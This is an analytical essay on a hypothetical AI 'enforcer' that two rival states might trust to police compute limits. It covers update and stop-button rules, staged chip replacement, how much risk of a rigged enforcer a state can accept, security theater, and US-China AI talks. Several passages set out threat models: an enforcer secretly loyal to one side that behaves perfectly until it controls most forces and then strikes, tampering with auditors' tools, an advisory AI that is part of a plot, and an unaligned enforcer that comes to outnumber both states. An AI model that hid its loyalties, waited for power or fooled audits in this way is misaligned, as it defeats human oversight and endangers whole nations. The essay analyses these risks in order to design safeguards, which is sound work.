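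An enforcer that people can change is open to capture. Leaving out the update mechanism would prevent this, but the enforcer would then keep its errors and soon become outdated.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitoring those above 10²². The parties could change both limits after signing, because better algorithms and data get more out of the same amount of computation. If these improvements halved the computation needed for a given model each year, then two years after signing, a lawful run at the 10²⁴ limit could produce a model that would have taken 4 × 10²⁴ operations at the start. That is about what Scher and colleagues estimate for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1.

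The enforcer's own abilities would also become outdated. Leskelä argues in *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* that an arbitrator among AI systems would have to keep growing to stay well ahead of the systems it judges. A and B would then have to replace the model from time to time and test each new one from scratch.

If every change needs the consent of both states, neither can turn the enforcer against the other, but each can protect an error that suits it. If the rules overlook B's warehouse of consumer graphics cards, B has no reason to agree to close the gap. A and B could weaken this veto by deciding what happens when they disagree. The treaty might lower the cap by a fifth every year unless both vote to keep it. That helps if the cap turns out to be too high, but if it is too low, the state that wants a strict cap can block the correction.

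Majority consent requires at least three voters. If any two of A, B and C can approve a change, B cannot block a repair that the other two want. But A then needs only C's help to rewrite the rules against B, so C becomes the obvious target for bribes and threats. Scher and colleagues would begin with a council of only the United States and China, where a majority and unanimity are the same. They expect the council to grow, but they note that an agreement can adapt most easily when few parties must approve a change.

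A stop button would let either state on its own halt the enforcer. It is the most direct protection against a captured enforcer, provided it is a simple switch the AI cannot influence. But a state caught cheating would also use it. If pressing it released all the chips from supervision, A could stop the enforcer and start a forbidden run. If pressing it shut down every chip in both countries, A could not gain a lead this way, but it could threaten B with a shutdown whenever B's economy depended more on chips than A's did.

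A limited stop might work better. Pressing the button could suspend the enforcer's power to act for three days while the sensors kept recording. If a forbidden run took 60 days, a state that could press the button once a year would gain at most 5 per cent of a run. But a state with a captured enforcer in its data centres would also have only three days to convince its rival or leave the treaty.

| Rule | An error that suits one state | Capturing the enforcer | A state caught cheating |
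|---|---|---|---|
| Both must consent | Remains | Requires both states' keys | Cannot change the rules alone |
| Any two of three must consent | Disappears if the other two agree | Requires one state and the third party | May escape if the third party helps |
| Either may stop it | Remains, but the other state can halt the enforcer | The victim can halt the enforcer | Can halt the enforcer too |

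A and B could combine these rules by requiring both states' consent for new weights and new rules, and giving each state a limited stop button for emergencies. Replacing a broken signature method is a technical repair, but it needs the strictest rule of all, not just approval by any two of three approvers, because it could enable every other change.

### Replacing the chips in stages

These rights are worth less once the enforcer controls a large part of each state's forces. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the United States and China gradually switch to chips that run only Consensus-1. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain that the countries do not have to find every old chip, because once a large majority of the chips on both sides run the enforcer, a government that wanted to attack would first have to win a civil war against its own machines. The countries can also replace the most important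 chips first, so that either government would have a lot to lose by breaking the treaty from early on.

Suppose states A and B each have forces of 100 units, all dependent on AI chips, and each has replaced the chips in 30 of them. If A openly breaks the treaty, its 30 converted units side with the enforcer. A then has 70 units against 130, made up of B's 100 and the 30 that A lost.

Now suppose A has kept its word, but the enforcer is secretly loyal to B. When B attacks, it has its own 100 units and the 30 converted units in A's forces. That gives B 130 and leaves A with 70, the same as before.

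| Share replaced on both sides | Forces left to a cheat, or to a victim of a disloyal enforcer | Forces against it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 110 |
| 30% | 70 | 130 |
| 50% | 50 | 150 |
| 90% | 10 | 190 |

It matters for the same reason that both states replace their chips at the same pace. If A had replaced 40 per cent and B only 20 per cent, A would have 60 against 140 if the enforcer sided with B, while B would have 80 against 120 if the enforcer sided with A. The faster state would also be less able to back out.

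The result changes when the two states' forces are unequal. If A starts with a force of 150 and B with 50, and both have replaced 30 per cent of their forces with the enforcer's, A can still break the treaty, because its remaining 105 outnumber the 95 that B and the enforcer have together. B and the enforcer outnumber A only once both states have replaced more than a third. If the enforcer secretly serves A, B has just 35 against 165 at the 30 per cent stage. The weaker state therefore waits longer for protection and is in a worse position if it has misjudged the enforcer.

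An enforcer that served neither state, like the one in the scenario's race ending, would be easier to resist early on. If A and B each started with 100 units of force and 30 per cent had been replaced, the enforcer would have 60 units against their combined 140, provided they realised in time that they had a common enemy. Once more than 50 per cent had been replaced, it would outnumber the two states combined. Stopping replacement below 50 per cent would leave them able to overpower the enforcer together while still deterring either from cheating alone, but it would not protect A from an enforcer loyal to B.

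A gradual handover also reveals less about the enforcer's loyalty than it seems to. If each side starts with 100 units of resources, a disloyal enforcer that struck after receiving 10 per cent from each would give its favoured side 110 units against 90. By waiting until it had 90 per cent, it could make the split 190 against 10, so it would have a strong reason to behave perfectly until then.

A stop button on each state's own converted chips would reduce the danger. If the enforcer turned against A, A could switch off its 30 units and have 70 against 100 instead of 70 against 130. But A could also switch them off if it broke the treaty, which would weaken the enforcer just as much.

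## How much assurance is enough to sign

The checks available to A and B can make a rigged enforcer less likely but cannot rule one out, so each state will have to decide whether to sign despite some remaining doubt. One argument for signing anyway is that the enforcer only has to offer better prospects than the alternative, which might be an arms race or a war.

### The break-even probability

Let D be what a working deal is worth to a state, N what it expects with no deal, and R what it gets if it signs and the enforcer turns out to be rigged against it. If the state puts the chance of a rigged enforcer at q, signing is worth (1 − q)D + qR on average. The state should therefore sign if

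q ≤ (D − N)/(D − R).

On a scale where a working deal is worth 100 and betrayal 0, a state that expects 60 without a deal should accept up to a 40 per cent risk of betrayal, and one that expects 90 should accept no more than 10 per cent.

A and B will rarely have the same limit. If A leads the AI race, it may expect 90 without a deal while B expects only 60. If both then put the risk of betrayal at 20 per cent, B should sign and A should refuse, even though they agree about the evidence. B could win A over by conceding something worth 13 points to each of them. A's limit would then rise to just over 20 per cent and B's would fall to 31 per cent, so both could sign.

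The limit also depends on how long a betrayal lasts. Suppose the 100 points come from ten years of a working deal at 10 points a year, and A would get 9 points a year without it. If A could detect a betrayal within a year and leave, it would lose one year's points and then collect 9 points a year for nine years, or 81 in all. A could then sign even if it thought the enforcer was slightly more likely to be rigged than not. If a betrayal could never be undone and would destroy A as a state, its value should be set far below 0.

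| A's position | D | N | R | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot leave the deal | 100 | 90 | 0 | 10% |
| Can leave after one bad year | 100 | 90 | 81 | 53% |
| Would not survive a betrayal | 100 | 90 | −900 | 1% |

A right to leave is worth this much only if A notices the betrayal and is still strong enough to leave. Once the enforcer's chips run most of A's forces, the last row of the table applies to A, even if the treaty allows it to withdraw.

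### Who estimates the risk

A saboteur may have deceived the people who estimate q. Suppose A starts with a 20 per cent suspicion that the enforcer is rigged and orders an audit that catches nine in ten rigged enforcers and never fails a sound one. If the enforcer passes, A's suspicion should fall to 2.4 per cent. But anyone able to rig the enforcer might also have tampered with the auditors' tools. If there is an even chance that a saboteur has done so, and the compromised tools always report a pass, A's suspicion should fall only to 12 per cent, which is above its limit of 10. Better tests would hardly help, because even an audit that caught every rigged enforcer when its tools were intact would leave the risk at 11 per cent.

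In the extreme case, the leaders get their estimate from an AI that is part of the plot, as China's leaders do from DeepCent-2 in *AI 2027*. That AI would recommend the deal whether or not the enforcer was sound, so its advice should not change q.

Leaders also depend on advisers for N. An adviser who wants the deal can exaggerate the danger of refusing it without misrepresenting the evidence about the enforcer. Persuading A that it can expect only 50 without a deal, instead of 90, raises A's limit from 10 to 50 per cent. A and B would be wise to get their forecasts of the race from people who have no part in building or auditing the enforcer.

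The formula also compares signing now with never signing, but A could wait for a second audit. If A puts the risk at 8.5 per cent, signing now is worth 91.5, slightly more than the 90 it expects without a deal. If the second audit were independent and caught nine in ten of the remaining rigged enforcers, A could refuse most of the bad deals, and its expected value would rise to 98.4. A should therefore wait unless the delay would lower its expected value by more than about 7 points. A delay might do so in a fast race, and B may have its own reasons to hurry A.

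### Small powers and short terms

A and B can give the enforcer its powers in stages. In the first year it could be limited to reporting what it detects, while inspectors check the same sites. Later it could reach verdicts that a panel of people has to confirm, and after that it could cut a building's power for an hour. Each stage could expire unless both governments renewed it, so a government with doubts could let it lapse by doing nothing.

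Trials like these are good at exposing honest mistakes. A year of real cases would show A and B how often the enforcer raises false alarms, which rules they wrote badly, and whether their officials can settle a dispute about a verdict. The trials are much less likely to expose disloyalty, because an enforcer that secretly favors one party can behave well until the stakes are high.

Patell and Guest (2026) analyse this problem for states in *Demonstrating Restraint*, asking how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use a decisive lead in AI to destroy them. Spending money on gestures of goodwill would not work, because an aggressive state would pay for the same gestures. It has even more to gain than a peaceful state from keeping its rivals calm until it is ready.

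How long a cheat waits to strike depends on how fast the enforcer's power grows. Suppose that power doubles at each stage, and the cheat's gain from striking is proportional to it. The cheat values a gain one stage later at nine-tenths of the same gain now, and an audit has a 10 per cent chance of exposing the cheat in the meantime. Waiting is then worth 2 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 1.62 times as much as striking now, so the cheat waits. If the enforcer's power grew by only 20 per cent a stage, waiting would be worth 0.97 times as much, and the cheat would do best to strike at the start, when it could do little harm.

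However, going from 1 per cent of the final powers to all of them takes seven stages if the powers double each time and 26 if they grow by a fifth. Better audits allow faster growth. If each stage carried a 20 per cent chance of exposing a cheat, the powers could grow by as much as 38 per cent a stage without giving the cheat a reason to wait for a later stage, and the handover would take 15 stages.

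This arithmetic works only for an impatient cheat whose gains rise smoothly. An AI may not mind waiting, which would leave the audits as the only pressure on it. Gains will also jump once the enforcer can overpower its victim, so any cheat that expects to reach that point has reason to wait for it. A and B should therefore keep auditing throughout a trial, however well the enforcer behaves.

### Equipment that comforts more than it proves

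The security writer Bruce Schneier coined the term "security theater" for measures that make people feel safer without doing much to stop an attacker. *Security Theater in Future Arms Control Regimes* (Johnston and Warner, 2010) predicted that arms control would suffer from it. Johnston and Warner worked at Argonne National Laboratory, finding ways to defeat security devices, and had studied hundreds of kinds of tamper-evident seal. They concluded that most programmes using seals were largely theatre, because the seals were easy to fake and inspectors had little training in spotting fakes.

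They were also sceptical about information barriers. They thought engineers could build a barrier that worked reliably and kept the host's secrets, but perhaps not one whose results inspectors could believe if the host built and ran it. They complained that research on making the results believable had focused on software, encryption and hidden switches, which they did not consider the most likely routes of attack.

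They drew up 25 warning signs from experience. These include great urgency to deploy something, developers who badly want the device to work, claims that it is almost impossible to defeat, and no one with a hacker's mentality among the people who have examined it. Another is that the device makes people feel good, since a thorough look at security usually leaves them more worried.

| Measure | Warning signs that typically apply, out of 25 |
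|---|---|
| Information barriers | 17 |
| Tamper-evident seals | 16 |
| Requiring two people for any crucial task | 6 |

The scores are Johnston and Warner's judgements, and some of the signs, such as the problem being extremely difficult, also apply to honest work. The signs are still a useful warning for A and B, because a joint enforcer would probably show many of them. Governments would be in a hurry, the technology would be new and complicated, and the people promoting it would believe they were preventing a war. If A's leaders saw sealed server racks and a row of green lights and concluded that the risk was 5 per cent when it was really 25, they would sign a deal they ought to refuse.

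Theatre can usefully stand in for real safeguards while negotiators work on them, and it gets inspectors into buildings where they can look around and talk to the staff. It becomes dangerous when leaders count it as evidence. Johnston and Warner recommend bringing in sceptics early and often, before the design is too expensive to change, and not letting the developers decide whether to adopt the system. A and B could each pay a team for every way it finds to defeat the enforcer's safeguards, and give no weight to any safeguard that nobody has seriously tried to break.

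### Who gains from the deal

Even a perfectly honest enforcer would be useless if A and B could not agree on terms. Friedman makes this objection in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* to Plan A, the *AI 2040* scenario's proposal for joint control of AI chips. China would want access to American algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is least likely to make. Beijing would see a deal that preserved America's lead as containment. Friedman argues that verification can show whether a state has broken a rule but cannot give it a reason to keep accepting the rule as power shifts.

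Friedman reports that the planners themselves put the chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years at about 48 per cent. If A let B catch up and the deal then collapsed, A might be left with 70 points instead of the 90 it could have had by refusing. Even if A knew the enforcer was honest, the deal would be worth only 85.6 points to A, so A should not sign. If a collapse also left B with 70, B should still sign at any risk up to 30 per cent.

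Friedman's argument is too strong if it means that enforcement never makes a bargain possible. An enforcer could make possible a deal that both states wanted but could not credibly promise to keep, as in Fearon's example of a rising power. It would not help if no division of the gains appealed to both states. A and B cannot learn from better audits which situation they are in.

Losing secrets through inspections reduces the gains further. Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials defended the talks with China partly because the talks offer Washington insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. Beijing can recognise this too and disclose less. If A expected an honest enforcer's inspections to leak secrets worth 5 points, a working deal would be worth 95 points to it, and the highest risk it could accept would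 fall from 10 per cent to about 5 per cent.

Some leaders also value sovereignty for its own sake. Friedman suggests that China's leaders might understand the dangers of AI and still prefer weaker systems that they control to stronger ones that foreigners could inspect. At the Shenzhen summit in November, Donald Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could control AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). An American president also cannot deliver a deal alone, because private companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls the money, and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent.

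The fate of New START supports Friedman's main point. The treaty allowed each side 18 inspections a year, and American and Russian inspectors carried them out for most of a decade. When the treaty expired in February 2026, the inspectors still knew how to check missiles and warheads, but the two governments no longer had enough reason to let them. The Trilateral Initiative had also ended mainly for political reasons.

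### States outside the bargain

A deal between A and B would bind many others in practice. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands make advanced chips or the machines that produce them, and Friedman expects each to bargain for exemptions, security guarantees and a share of the profits. He especially criticises a proposal in *AI 2040* to put Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia, where each rival could destroy the other's. Canada and Mongolia would host targets, and in a crisis the owners might feel they had to use the computers before they lost them.

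Countries that only buy AI have less to bargain with. Asia Times reported in July 2026 that China had formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mostly in the Global South. If a cap held back the models those countries rely on for medicine or farming, they would bear part of the burden without having had a vote. q doesn't measure this risk, because the enforcer could be honest, do exactly what A and B intended, and still leave such a country worse off.

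A and B have selfish reasons to listen to these countries. A third state that considers the enforcer illegitimate can shelter undeclared chips, and it has a motive to corrupt the system. A and B could give host countries a seat on the panel that reviews verdicts, and require the host's consent before the enforcer acts on its territory. But each extra consent requirement gives a cheat another government to turn to for protection, as happens at the IAEA when friendly governments vote on breaches.

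China's official position is that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI. Its foreign ministry repeated this in September when a reporter asked whether talks with Washington would be a sufficient global framework, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

### Reassurance without an enforcer

The leading state might also reduce the danger of war by making its own promises credible. Patell and Guest point out that a rival considering an attack is probably unsure whether AI can give any state a decisive advantage, whether the United States is about to get one, and whether it would use it to destroy the rival. If the rival put these chances at 50, 50 and 40 per cent, each assuming the one before, it would see a 10 per cent chance of being destroyed. The United States would only need to reassure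 the rival enough to make attacking look worse than waiting.

Most ways to do this are weak for the same reason that war is tempting. A state that breaks its word normally suffers for it in later dealings, but a state with overwhelming power might no longer care. Intentions can also change, since elections bring in new people and power may change those already in office. Patell and Guest see more promise in escrow, in which the United States would deposit assets and lose them if it broke its word. The deposit might have to be enormous, though, to outweigh the gains from domination.

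A stronger guarantee would be to build AI systems that refuse to help destroy another country, whoever gives the order. Rivals would then have to verify that the known systems would refuse, that no secret systems existed, and that the known ones would not help build a successor without the same limits. These are much the same problems that A and B face with an enforcer. Patell and Guest conclude that restraint is hard to make credible if everyone is sure America will gain overwhelming power, and more feasible if its rivals are realistically uncertain whether it will.

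If A's promises reassured B, B would be harder to persuade to accept an enforcer. If they raised what B expected without a deal from 60 to 75, for example, B's limit would fall from 40 to 25 per cent. This is no reason for A to avoid reassuring B, since reassurance and the enforcer are both meant to prevent a war.

### Where the United States and China stand

During Trump's visit to China in May, the US and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The first session took place in September during a round of trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). There, US Treasury Secretary Bessent proposed a system for reporting AI incidents, while chip export controls stayed off the agenda (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026).

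The two governments adopted the idea at their Washington summit a few days later, but they still use different names for its subject. The White House calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, and China's State Council calls them the AI Dialogue (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). In mid-November it was still not public who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*). As described, the channel relies on each country to report its own accidents, so it does not yet do even the first of an enforcer's jobs, which is to detect what a party would rather hide.

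Before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. Three days before he met Xi Jinping, the US Commerce Department again tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent abroad (AsiaOne). Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the chip dispute was still unresolved after the meeting.

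Xi told Trump that AI should always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). This principle goes further than their pledge about military decisions. An enforcer that reported to a panel of people could fit the principle, but one that cut the power to a data centre on its own authority would be hard to reconcile with it.

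Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, thinks binding agreements with meaningful enforcement are probably impossible for now. He proposes that each country make its own AI safer for its own reasons and share some of what it learns. A technique that made a model 25 per cent safer and only 2 per cent more capable would be worth giving even to an adversary. Talks between the two countries would let each judge whether the other understood a danger and had worked on it, which is difficult to fake in a long technical conversation. Neither side would need to trust the other's intentions.

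Friedman also favours starting small, with limited inspections, concessions that either side can reverse, outside help in settling disputes, and notice periods for withdrawal. He would consider relaxing chip export controls in return for Chinese commitments. Sheehan opposes such bargaining because he expects a government to be half-hearted about safety measures it adopts only as a concession. An enforcer could detect some kinds of half-heartedness, such as an undeclared training run, but it could not make a government's engineers look hard for dangers in their own models.

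Friedman criticizes Plan A but calls verification research a sensible investment. He notes that, by the planners' own assessment, core work on physical inspection, honest reporting and large-scale monitoring has not started or is behind schedule. This research would be useful even if the talks stalled, because A and B need it to estimate q credibly.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. They still have to settle tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce.
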